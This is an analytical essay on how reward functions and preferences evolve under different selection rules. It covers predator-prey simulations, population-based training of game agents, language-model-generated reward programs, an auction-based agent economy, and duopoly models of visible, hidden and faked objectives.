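In the worlds so far, the main thing that agents did to one another was to compete for food. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, put two species in one world, each with its own evolving rewards. Prey eat food items, and predators eat prey by touching them with their mouths. A catch gives the predator 60 per cent of the prey's energy, usually 6 to 10 units. Prey need 20 to 30 units to breed, while predators need 240 to 260, the energy from roughly 25 to 40 catches. As before, newborns inherit reward weights with mutations and learn their behaviour from scratch. Agents die of hunger or age, and prey can also be eaten. The reward at each step is now

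r = w_eat × (items or prey eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (motor output as a share of its maximum) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of the nearest visible prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of the nearest visible predator)

Closeness runs from 0 (nothing in range) to 1 (contact). A prey agent with a negative w_pred has something like fear, because it loses reward whenever it sees a predator nearby. It cannot learn from being eaten, so it needs a penalty that comes before the attack. A prey agent with a positive w_prey earns reward for being near other prey, which Kanagawa and Doya call a social reward.

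Five runs of about ten million steps each gave the following weights.

| Weight | In prey | In predators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating | Strongly positive | Strongly positive |
| Movement | Positive in every run | Positive in some runs, negative in others |
| Seeing prey | Positive in most runs | Positive in most runs, near zero in two |
| Seeing predators | Mostly negative in three runs, mostly positive in two | Almost always positive |

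Predators probably developed a positive weight for seeing other predators because following one can lead to prey. Their movement weight is harder to explain because it became negative in some runs and positive in others. Kanagawa and Doya point out that predators feed less often than prey and have more need to save energy, but this would explain only the negative values.

Chance is plausibly part of the answer, because it has more effect in small populations, and on average only about 23 predators were alive at a time, compared with about 350 prey. Predators also went through only 47 to 59 generations in each run, while prey went through 473 to 501, so selection had far less opportunity to act on the predators' rewards.

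Most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators in only two runs, the same two in which predators had almost no reward for seeing prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that when prey approach predators, there is less selection pressure on predators to be attracted to prey. Prey in these runs also had strongly positive social rewards. They suggest that living in groups had partly replaced the need for each animal to avoid predators. Both explanations fit the reward weights, but two runs cannot establish which species changed first or whether one change caused the other.

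### Two lineages with different defences

Prey with opposite attitudes to predators also lived in the same world. In the first of the five runs, the family tree of the prey split after about five million steps into two branches, which Kanagawa and Doya call P1 and P2. Members of P1 mostly had a positive weight for seeing predators. They relied on living in larger groups and turned away less sharply when they met a predator. Members of P2 feared predators and tended to dislike other prey, so they were more often alone and relied on escape, turning away more sharply. P2 overtook P1 in numbers between eight and nine million steps.

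Agents with positive weights for seeing predators also coexisted with agents with negative weights in the other four runs, though which type was more common differed. Kanagawa and Doya infer that both defences can work in the same population, and that agents may benefit from doing the opposite of what most others do. If so, each type would do better when rare, and neither would eliminate the other.

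A slow replacement would look much like stable coexistence for a long time. At this world's pace, three to four million steps are about 140 to 190 generations. If P2 had begun as a single agent among 350, a constant advantage of 3 to 4 per cent per generation would have been enough to bring it level with P1 in that time. P2 would then go on to displace P1 completely. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could start new runs with a few members of one lineage among many of the other, and then do the reverse. If the rare lineage grows in both cases, the coexistence is stable.

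### Stronger hunters, more food and pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya then varied the size of the predators' mouths. A larger mouth lets a predator catch prey from a wider range of angles. Prey facing large-mouthed predators evolved stronger fear, stronger social rewards and a weaker reward for eating. Predators with small mouths evolved a stronger reward for eating, probably because they had fewer chances to feed. In predators with large mouths, the average weight for eating became negative.

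Kanagawa and Doya think a distaste for eating may have kept large-mouthed predators from wiping out their own food supply. In one run with large mouths, predators with high rewards for eating and for seeing prey died out after two million steps, following a sudden fall in the number of prey. But restraint would help every predator in the area, including those that don't practise it, so it is unclear how the restrained ones would gain an advantage. A simpler possibility is that large-mouthed predators catch enough prey by bumping into them, so their reward for eating hardly affects how many offspring they leave.

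When Kanagawa and Doya raised the food supply from 0.4 to 0.6 items per step, the average number of prey fell from 375 to 342 and the number of predators rose from 18.5 to 25.4. Most prey in the world with the most food had a positive reward weight for seeing predators, even though there were more predators to avoid. In the world with the least food, more prey evolved a dislike of company, perhaps because prey that forage alone don't have to share what they find.

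In a final set of runs, stationary pitfalls replaced the predators, and an agent lost 10 units of energy when it touched one. The weight for seeing pitfalls became positive in all five reported runs. Food tended to accumulate around the pits, so approaching them was dangerous but worthwhile, and some agents survived three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting is important for the evolution of fear. But their comparison cannot isolate hunting. Unlike the predators, the pits stay still, rarely kill at once, never multiply and have food around them, and any of these differences could explain the result. Runs with pits that kill on contact, or with no extra food around them, would help separate the causes.

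### How far five runs can go

The evidence for a positive weight on normal food is much stronger than the evidence on fear. The positive weight appeared in all five baseline runs of the 2024 study, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if its sign were random. It appeared again when Kanagawa and Doya enlarged the area, moved the food around or added poor and poisonous items. Fear was the majority trait in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true frequency anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

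Comparisons between worlds provide even weaker evidence. In the 2024 study, strong rewards for movement evolved in two of the five baseline runs and in none of the five runs where the food moved between corners. Kanagawa and Doya see this as a sign that moving food makes learning more important and rewards more economical. But if each run had a 40 per cent chance of evolving such rewards whether or not the food moved, five runs would still produce none about 8 per cent of the time.

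The same rules nevertheless led to different majorities in different runs. Kanagawa and Doya began every run with weights close to zero, so the differences must come from chance events during the runs. It is less clear whether those differences would last, because in the run with the two prey lineages, the majority at seven million steps differed from the majority at ten million.

Extinctions also affect which results appear. With the richest food supply, they were so frequent that Kanagawa and Doya used only five of thirteen runs. A reward function that spread through its population and then drove it extinct would be missing from the reported weights, even though selection had favoured it until then. In their 2024 study, they set the amount of energy agents used so that populations would persist. Doubling the energy used for movement led to extinction in all ten test runs, and doubling the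 basic energy needed to stay alive did so in nine out of ten.

The agents' simple bodies also limit the conclusions. Kanagawa and Doya chose the two or four things that an agent could find rewarding, so a reward for anything else could not evolve. Their agents also start life with no skills, which makes a reward for moving especially useful. Ackley and Littman's agents inherit the starting weights of their action network as well as their goals, so selection can give them good behaviour at birth. If Kanagawa and Doya's agents could inherit skills too, strong rewards for movement should become less common, because a newborn that already knows how to forage has less need of a reward for moving.

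## What happens when engineers breed reward functions?

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, newborn agents inherited their parents' rewards but had to learn every skill from scratch, and nobody chose which agents would breed. Engineers who breed reward functions pick the criterion for copying, and they can copy what an agent has learned along with its rewards.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method of this kind at DeepMind. It trains many neural networks at the same time. Besides its weights, each network has hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning process such as how far each step of learning changes the weights. Every member of the population goes through the same cycle:

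1. It trains for a while with its current hyperparameters.
2. The program measures its performance on the metric the engineers care about.
3. If it performs badly, it may replace its weights and hyperparameters with copies of a better member's.
4. The program makes random changes to the copied hyperparameters, and training continues.

The metric used in the second step can differ from the signal the network learns from in the first. The reward function can therefore be one of the hyperparameters, while a different measure determines which reward functions spread.

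Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but a learner can only follow a substitute, 1.2 − (ax² + by²), in which a and b are hyperparameters. With a = 1 and b = 0, the learner brings x to zero and leaves y at 0.9, for a true score of 0.39. Swapping the values gives the same score. If a copy of the first learner then mutates to a = 0 and b = 1, it inherits x = 0, brings y to zero as well, and reaches the maximum of 1.2. The lineage gets there by following two wrong objectives in turn. Anyone who looked only at the final model would find an objective that ignores x.

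The method is, in its inventors' words, "inherently greedy". It copies whatever performs best now, so a reward function that would improve performance only after long training may disappear before then.

### Rewards for capturing a flag

The best-known use of the method on rewards is in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. Games last five minutes, and the map changes every game.

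The agents had to win, but those rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Discounting may be one reason. An agent acts 15 times per second and multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a win 30 seconds away counts for about 1 per cent of its full value, and at the start of the game it counts for practically nothing.

Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 game events. The inner loop maximised the expected discounted sum of these rewards, and the outer loop maximised the probability that the agent's team would win. The table below compares the signs of the evolving rewards with the game's default points, which some of the comparison agents used as a fixed reward.

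| Event | Default points | Evolving reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent captures the flag | 6 | Positive |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | Positive |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | Positive |
| Agent picks up the flag, returns its own flag, or tags an opponent without the flag | 1 each | Positive |
| Teammate picks up or returns a flag | 0 | Positive |
| Agent is tagged, with or without the flag | 0 | Negative |
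| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0 | Negative |

The evolving rewards started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. From time to time, the program compared an agent with another from the population, using past results to estimate the chance that a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. If the estimate was below 70 per cent, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent in either direction, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. At that rate, about half of all copies kept all 13 rewards unchanged, and a reward needed four upward changes to double. Because a 20 per cent change cannot turn a reward into a penalty, evolution could adjust how much each event mattered but not the engineers' choice of which events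 were good or bad.

Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end of training.

For beginners, picking up the flag is a plausible proxy for capturing it, since an agent has to reach a flag before it can capture it. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, a reward that helps beginners stays useful because every newborn is a beginner. The Capture the Flag agents inherited their policies, so the whole population became more experienced and no longer needed that reward. Their opponents were also improving, which probably made defence more valuable. The changes in reward fit this explanation, but some may have spread only because the agents that carried them had good policies.

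### Did evolving the rewards help?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained several reduced versions of their agent. Two of them, both using population-based training and the same simpler network, differed only in their rewards. One kept the default points, while the other evolved its rewards. In a transfer test called fetch, two copies of an agent carry flags with no opponents on the map. The pair with default points scored 14 flags per match, and the pair with evolved rewards scored 23. The full agent, which also had a network that worked on two timescales, scored 37.

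That is a large gain on a task none of these agents had trained for, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution. The default points give nothing for seven of the 13 events and contain no penalties, while the evolving rewards covered every event from the start. Comparing the evolved agents with agents given fixed random rewards for all 13 events would show how much of the improvement came from selection.

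Selection also favoured agents that beat the rest of the population, but these agents weren't necessarily hard for others to beat. The full agents won more often than strong human players in a tournament. But after practising for six hours on a single unfamiliar map, two professional games testers learned the agents' preferred routes and won consistently. When the maps changed every game, the testers won only a quarter of the time, even after twelve hours of practice.

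### Reward functions written by language models

Evolution in these experiments could only adjust numbers in a table that people had designed. Niekum's genetic programming could produce new formulas, but random edits to a program often yield code that doesn't run or makes no sense. Language models can make edits that are more likely to work. In Eureka, an early example published by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues in 2024, a language model writes the code of a reward function and revises it using the training results.

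Methods of this type usually start from a task that somebody wants done, but Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, removed the task. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, evolves a population of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a policy trained on it. The reward function is a short Python program that scores each step an agent takes. It may keep a memory within an episode, so it can also reward sequences of actions.

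In every generation, the system trains a new policy for each new reward function and leaves the surviving policies from earlier generations unchanged. It then scores every policy under every reward function. With N policy-reward pairs, this gives an N × N matrix F, where F[i, j] is the average total reward policy i collects under reward function j. Bolouri and colleagues call it a cross-fitness matrix, although its entries are scores, not numbers of copies.

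A pair survives if its policy gets the highest score of all policies under its own reward function, and if this score is also higher than that of a policy that acts at random. In symbols, pair i survives when

F[i, i] = max over k of F[k, i], and F[i, i] > F[random, i]

### The survival rule on a small matrix

Suppose a population has three pairs, A, B and C, with these scores:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
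| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy B | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy C | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Random policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule compares scores within a column. Policy A has the highest score under reward A, and policy C has the highest under reward C, so both pairs survive. Under reward B, policy B scores 6 and policy C scores 7, so the system deletes pair B, even though policy B did far better than chance and had learned most of the behavior that earns reward B. With more training, policy B might have reached 7.5, enough for the pair to survive.

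Larger rewards don't help a pair survive, because they raise every score in the column. An unconditional reward doesn't help either, because a random policy collects it too. If two reward functions ask for nearly the same behaviour, the better of the two policies will probably lead in both columns, so only one pair survives. The rule therefore favours objectives that an agent can learn in the time available and that no other agent already serves better. It doesn't test whether an objective is worth pursuing, and it would keep a faulty reward program if an agent could learn to exploit the fault.

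Bolouri and colleagues describe a population with two measures. They first rescale each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. *Specialist quality* is the average of the rescaled scores on the diagonal, here (1 + 0.8 + 1) / 3, or 0.93. *Behavioural diversity* is the average cosine distance over all pairs of policies, with each policy's row taken as a vector. This distance is 0 for two rows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Policies B and C are close together, at 0.19, while A is far from both, at 1.00 and 0.88, so the average is 0.69.

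These measures depend heavily on which policies are in the population. If only A and C remain, rescaling gives each policy a 1 on its own reward and a 0 on the other, so both measures reach their maximum. This happens even if each policy is only slightly better than the other on its own reward. Comparing scores between populations of different sizes is therefore risky.

### The Planner and the Mutator

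The survival rule determines which pairs stay, and a language model called the Planner selects which ones have offspring. The Planner receives the reward programs, the matrix and the two measures, and sets the number of new reward functions. For each one, it selects zero to three survivors as parents and writes an instruction. A second language model, the Mutator, turns the instruction and the parents' code into a new program. The system discards programs that don't run and allows up to three more attempts.

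The Planner is prompted to try radical changes when quality is high and diversity is low, and small, simple ones when quality is low and diversity is high. The Mutator is prompted to aim for simple rewards and interesting behaviour, and to avoid repeating rewards from a list of earlier ones. Some features of the surviving objectives may therefore come from these instructions and the language models' own tendencies, not just from selection. When Bolouri and colleagues changed the language model in one environment, final diversity ranged from 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, while quality stayed close to 1.

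Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler methods that use the same training and survival rule. *Direct Mutation* has no Planner and makes one variation of each survivor. *Independent Generation* also creates one new reward function per survivor, but without using any parent.

### Quality and diversity

They ran each method three times in four simulated environments. One was a card game with no built-in goal, in which an agent moves cards between a deck, its hand and three places on a table. The other three were a pole on a moving cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called Cheetah. Runs lasted 15 generations in the card game and six in the others. The table shows averages over the four environments.

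| | Independent Generation | Direct Mutation | Habitats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, average over generations | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Quality, final population | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Diversity, average over generations | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Diversity, final population | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Habitats had no consistent advantage in quality, but its final populations were the most diverse in all four environments. If the three methods were equally good at producing diversity, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 81. The individual comparisons are weaker evidence. In the card game, for example, final diversity was 0.67 for Habitats and 0.39 for Direct Mutation, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.27 over three runs. The Planner is also given the diversity score and told to raise it when it is low. Neither baseline works this way, so some advantage in diversity is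 expected.

The evolved behaviours look different. One Cheetah policy galloped backwards, another crawled with its belly near the ground, and a third jumped up and down on the spot. In the cart task, one objective rewarded spinning the pole fast while staying near the centre of the track. Its descendant kept the term for staying central but rewarded holding the pole upright and still. In the card game, an early reward function required three cards in ascending order. Later ones required equal steps between the cards, and then steps of exactly one.

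What counts as learnable depends on how long policies train. In the main experiments, policies for the three moving bodies trained for only 100,000 steps, and very few in the hopper's final populations had clearly beaten chance in distinct ways. In a longer check, Bolouri and colleagues allowed 10 million steps for the cart and 50 million for the other two bodies, and Habitats still had the highest diversity.

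### Reuse on ten unseen tasks

Bolouri and colleagues also ran a more independent test of whether the evolved policies were useful for other tasks. They chose ten card tasks before evolution began and kept them out of the prompts and the training. They then drew 15 surviving policies at random from each final population, froze them, and trained a new controller to choose one of the 15 at every step. The controller played against a policy trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the controller won, counting a draw as half a win.

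| Controller's training episodes | Independent Generation | Direct Mutation | Habitats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 48% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 53% | 62% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 57% | 62% |

The Habitats controller had half as much training as its opponent but won more often than it lost. Its lead over Direct Mutation at that stage of training amounted to less than one task in ten, and Direct Mutation was slightly ahead at 5,000 episodes. On five of the tasks, the Habitats controller and its opponent both averaged 10.00, so those comparisons were draws. The other two libraries also had higher average scores than the from-scratch policy on the three tasks where Habitats clearly beat it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a library of skills at all.

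Several of the tasks also closely resemble objectives that evolved in the Habitats runs. One requires cards in ascending order, another requires three equal cards, and a third requires two equal cards around a different one. The agents hadn't seen the tasks before, but they had practised similar ones.

The comparison leaves out the episodes used to evolve the policies. Training the 15 policies took 300,000 episodes, not counting the policies that died out or were not drawn. If the library saves 10,000 episodes on each new task, it needs at least 30 tasks to save as many episodes as that training used.

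### When one policy displaces several objectives

In one card-game run, a new reward function called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* combined multiplication with evenly spaced sequences. The policy trained on it outperformed four established specialists at the tasks they were trained for: putting cards in order, spacing them evenly, forming consecutive runs and finding divisible pairs. The survival rule therefore eliminated all four specialists and their reward functions.

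The population could satisfy the lost objectives better than before, because the newcomer's policy served them. But only survivors can be parents, so later rewards could no longer descend from the four lost ones. Diversity fell until the Planner and Mutator produced new objectives involving prime numbers, even numbers and divisibility. A similar takeover happened later in the second run, while the third kept a broad mixture throughout.

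Bolouri and colleagues see the recovery as an example of what the Planner is for. This is plausible, but it is a single case, and they don't show how the baselines recover from similar takeovers. They also list broader limits: four simulated environments, three runs per method, and total computation that varied with population size. The survival rule relies on only a few test episodes, so it may also delete a pair that was nearly tied for first.

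### Selection by earnings

An agent in Habitats can survive without being useful to any other agent. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), survival depends on what agents are worth to one another. The agents all run on the same frozen language model but have different prompts. One prompt determines when an agent is willing to act, and another determines how it acts. Each agent also has some wealth and a fixed bid.

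At every step of a task, the willing agents enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward from the task. Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 3 and a checker bids 5, and they act in that order. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3 from the solver, a profit of 1. The solver pays 3 and receives 5, a profit of 2. If the answer is right and earns a reward of 10, the checker makes a profit of 5. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 5, but the planner and the solver keep their profits. They stop earning only when the agents that pay them go bankrupt.

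Agents also pay a periodic rent, and the system removes any agent whose wealth drops below zero. It replaces them with new agents, whose prompts are either mutated versions of rich agents' prompts or corrected versions of failed agents' prompts. The first time a new agent is willing to act, it bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid never changes after that.

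A child inherits only its parent's prompts, with changes. It starts with the same wealth as any other newcomer, its bid depends on the competition at entry, and the underlying language model doesn't learn. None of these agents has a reward function that it tries to maximise, so a child cannot inherit one. If an agent has an objective, it is the task in its prompt, such as searching company filings with a particular tool. Money determines which prompts get copied, but an agent can become rich without aiming to make money.

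Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation approaches the value of the best agent available for it. Agents that bid more than they earn go bankrupt, and newcomers outbid those that bid much less. The proof assumes that payoffs don't change over time and that mutation keeps supplying nearly optimal agents. It also has a gap when agents collude. Payments between cartel members cancel out, so selection acts on the cartel instead of the individual. A member that contributes nothing can survive if the others support it and the cartel as a whole doesn't lose money.

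On a set of financial research questions, the economy answered 52.5 per cent correctly on average, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with access to every tool. The average fell to 26 per cent without new agents based on failed ones, and to 33.5 per cent without copies of rich agents. In mathematics, the economy averaged 43.9 per cent with one model, below the single agent's 51.9. The headline score of 57 per cent comes from the economy's best run with that model.

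When Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent with all the tools to the financial economy, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers suggest that the generalist's prompt filled up with broad instructions, while the specialists' prompts became more precise. The auction may also have contributed, because an agent in the economy has to pay each time it acts, whereas a policy in Habitats competes in every column of the matrix for free. The evidence comes from one benchmark, so a stronger generalist might still win.

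### An idle agent under three rules

The creature in the pasture that was rewarded for standing still achieved its objective and starved. A Capture the Flag player with the same reward would lose its matches, and a better player's policy and rewards would soon replace its own. In the Economy of Minds, an agent that never acts earns nothing and goes bankrupt paying rent. In Habitats, an agent rewarded for standing still could survive indefinitely. It would earn more reward than a random policy, which moves about, so its policy and reward function would be safe until another policy earned more of the same reward.

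The agent's objective is the same in each case, and only the survival rule differs. Depending on that rule, the objective that survives is one that helps agents win games, one that gets them paid, or one that an agent can learn and no other agent already serves better.

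## What changes when rivals can see an agent's objective and respond?

No agent in the experiments so far could inspect another's reward function before acting. In Capture the Flag, a player's rewards affected its opponents only through its actions on the map. If rivals know an agent's objective in advance, they may treat the agent differently, and their reactions then help determine the objective's fitness.

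Economists study this with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari. Each agent has preferences, the economists' word for an objective, and chooses the action that best satisfies them. It also receives a material payoff, such as food or money, which determines how many copies it leaves. Agents meet in random pairs and can usually see each other's preferences. They play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither agent would do better by its own preferences if it alone changed its action. Preferences that lead to higher average material payoffs become more common. Selection is the outer loop, as before, but the model skips the inner loop by assuming that agents have already learned how to play.

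*An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) uses the approach to explain why agents retaliate after the harm is done. Suppose a creature in the pasture has stored 10 units of food and a neighbour can steal 4. If the owner chases the thief, the owner loses 1 unit, the thief loses 6, and the stolen food isn't recovered. An owner that cares only about its store lets the thief go and keeps 6. An owner that enjoys revenge would chase the thief, so neighbours that can see this leave it alone, and it keeps all 10. If neighbours can't see that it enjoys revenge, they rob it too, and it ends up with 5 after the chase. The taste for revenge works as a commitment because it makes believable a threat that a creature interested only in food would have no reason to carry out.

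Rivals can also respond by refusing to deal with an agent. In the model in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), two farmers trade only if each accepts the other's type, so a type's fitness depends partly on how many others will trade with it.

### A duopoly with visible objectives

Two firms sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, production costs nothing, and a firm's material payoff is its profit. A firm that wants only profit (a profit-seeker) maximizes it by producing (12 − q)/2 units when its rival produces q. Two profit-seekers therefore produce 4 units each. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

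A volume-seeker acts as though each unit it sells were worth 3 more than the price, so its best output is (15 − q)/2 when its rival produces q. When a profit-seeker recognises a volume-seeker, it expects a large output and cuts its own.

| Firms | Outputs | Price | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two profit-seekers | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Volume-seeker and profit-seeker | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
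| Two volume-seekers | 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |

The volume-seeker cares less about profit than the profit-seeker but makes more of it in any mixture of the two types, because it earns 18 instead of 16 against a profit-seeker and 10 instead of 9 against another volume-seeker. If fitness equals profit, volume-seekers grow from 1 per cent of a large population to half in about 40 generations. Selection therefore lowers average profit, from 16 to about 13.25 over that time and eventually to 10. Customers benefit because the price falls from 4 to 2.

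If mutation can change the weight, meaning the extra value of 3 per unit, the best weight against a rival with weight v is (12 − v)/4. That gives 3 against a profit-seeker but only 2.25 against a rival with weight 3. The population settles at 2.4, the weight that is the best reply to itself. Each firm then produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52.

A firm's owner could use the same effect deliberately. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, connect it to research on strategic delegation, in which someone gains by having a delegate with different preferences play for them. An owner who wants only profit can earn 18 by publicly hiring a manager who also cares about volume, as long as the other owner doesn't do the same.

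### The same duopoly with hidden objectives

Now suppose firms cannot see each other's objectives. A lone volume-seeker enters a large population of profit-seekers. Its rival expects another profit-seeker and still produces 4 units. The volume-seeker produces (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5 units, the price falls to 2.5, and the volume-seeker earns 13.75. Profit-seekers nearly always meet each other and earn 16, so selection removes the newcomer.

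The newcomer does hurt its rival more than itself, since the rival earns only 10. Harm to one firm barely changes the average profit among thousands, but in a small population it lowers the average that the newcomer has to beat. A hidden weight w reduces its owner's profit by w²/4 and its rival's by 2w, so in a population of N firms the newcomer earns more than the average profit-seeker if w is below 8/(N − 1). With 100 firms, w must be below about 0.08, but with three firms even a weight of 3 would give the newcomer an advantage.

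### Why some distortion nearly always pays

Comparing the two cases for any weight w shows where the advantage comes from. Against a profit-seeker, a firm with weight w earns

- 16 + 4w/3 − 2w²/9 if the rival sees the weight
- 16 − w²/4 if the rival doesn't.

For a weight of 0.1, these come to 16.13 and 15.998. If the rival produces 4 units, a firm earns the most profit by also producing 4, so producing slightly more reduces its profit very little. The rival's cutback, however, is proportional to the weight. As the weight shrinks, the loss from producing more therefore shrinks much faster than the gain from the rival's cutback.

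Heifetz and colleagues generalised this argument. Distorting an agent's objective can change its payoff through its own behaviour, which they call the direct effect, and through other agents' behaviour, which they call the indirect effect. At an equilibrium between undistorted agents, a small distortion has no direct effect to a first approximation, and the indirect effect is almost never zero. Either a small positive distortion or a small negative one must therefore raise the agent's payoff. They proved that in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions, some nonzero degree of distortion benefits an agent whose opponent is undistorted, and the population does not converge to pure payoff maximisation. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions are as rare as points on a single line within a square.

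The proof assumes that agents see each other's preferences perfectly and choose from a continuous range of actions. It also assumes that payoffs vary smoothly and that play settles on an equilibrium away from the limits of that range. Every degree of distortion must be present at the start, and types with higher average payoffs must grow faster. Games with only a few possible actions, such as "steal" or "don't steal", need a separate analysis, because a small distortion may not change anyone's choice.

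The theorem also doesn't determine which distortion evolves. Under the same game and selection rule, the population's final objective and profit can depend on which distortion mutation supplies. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues proved that the duopoly converges to a positive weight on output. If mutation instead supplies spite, a firm counts its rival's profit as a loss to itself. A formula that DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, take from earlier work gives a stable weight of −1/3 on the rival's profit. Each firm would then produce 4.5 units and earn 13.5.

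The proxies helped Singh and colleagues' learners by making up for the learners' own limits, so they became less necessary as the learners improved. A distortion that works by changing other agents' behaviour doesn't depend on such limits. In the duopoly, the firms calculate perfectly and the volume-seeker still wins, provided its rival can see the weight it puts on volume and adjusts to it.

### Hidden and partly hidden preferences

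In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (1997) study agents whose preferences are hidden and can differ from fitness, with selection acting on the fitness of the actions they choose. Here, by contrast, aggregate play must end up as a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness. In the duopoly, this means each firm produces 4 units. The result restricts only what agents do, so it does not rule out any preference that leads to the same output.

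Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied a society that splits into subgroups to interact. If nobody can observe preferences, then preferences that aim directly at material payoff are globally stable in a large set of environments, so the population returns to them from any starting mixture. In essentially any standard environment they are at least locally stable, meaning they withstand small disturbances. Both results require many subgroups. The calculation for small populations suggests this is because, with few subgroups, an agent can get ahead by harming the others in its own.

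Most real cases presumably lie in between. Suppose a firm's rival sees its objective in a share p of matches, and each firm knows whether its rival has seen it. A weight of 3 then earns 18p + 13.75(1 − p) against profit-seekers, which is more than 16 only if p is above 53 per cent. Smaller weights can beat 16 at a lower p, and for any p above zero, some positive weight earns more than 16. If the rival sees the objective in one match out of ten, the best weight is about 0.27 and earns 16.018. That advantage of about 0.1 per cent would matter in a very large population, but among 100 firms chance would far outweigh it.

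Heifetz and colleagues studied a different kind of partial visibility, in which each firm receives a noisy signal of the other's weight. They proved that the population in such a duopoly still doesn't converge to profit-seeking. In a working paper, they found that it settles at the same weight as with perfect observation, which is 2.4 here by their formula. The proof covers only imperfect substitutes. It also requires the noise to be limited in size, so that a sufficiently extreme signal rules out an ordinary profit-seeker. They could not extend their general theorem to noisy signals, because such games typically have many equilibria and the prediction depends on which one agents play.

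### Secret handshakes

The duopoly's firms could each earn much more than 11.52. If each produced 3 units, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, the highest average profit the two firms can achieve. This outcome is efficient in the sense that it maximises the players' total payoff, which leaves out anyone outside the game, such as customers.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007, by Heller and Mohlin's account, that only efficient outcomes are stable if agents observe each other's preferences perfectly or with a high enough probability. The apparent contradiction with the stable weight of 2.4 comes from which mutants can appear. Heifetz and colleagues consider one family of distortions at a time, while Dekel and his co-authors allow every possible preference in games with finitely many actions.

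A firm may be completely indifferent between outcomes. It is then willing to play any action, so it can produce 4.8 units against the incumbents and 3 against its own kind. It earns 11.52 against an incumbent, the same as incumbents earn against each other, and 18 against another indifferent mutant. This is known as the *secret handshake*, an idea from a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson. A lone mutant has no advantage, and when mutants are 1 per cent of the population, their average profit is 11.58 against the incumbents' 11.52. The type must therefore first become noticeably common by chance.

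Even in a population that produces the efficient output, a firm can gain by producing more. Against a rival that produces 3 units, it would earn the most by producing 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. The efficient output lasts only while firms can recognise a type that intends to do this and punish it by flooding the market.

### Can agents fake their preferences?

Larry Samuelson pointed out in 2001 that the results for visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics. If a profit-seeker can make itself look exactly like a volume-seeker with a weight of 3, and others believe it, its rival cuts output to 3. The mimic then produces 4.5, whereas a real volume-seeker would produce 6. The table gives each type's profit against each kind of rival.

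| | Against a profit-seeker | Against a volume-seeker | Against a mimic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit-seeker | 16 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Volume-seeker | 18 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Mimic | 20.25 | 12.25 | 17.5 |

The mimic never does worse than the real volume-seeker, and it does better against the other two types. Two mimics earn 17.5 each when they meet, because each takes the other for a volume-seeker and limits its own output. That cannot last, since each expects the other to produce 5 units and finds that it produces 3.5. Once firms stop trusting the objectives their rivals appear to have, objectives are in effect hidden again, and the remaining volume-seekers lose money and disappear.

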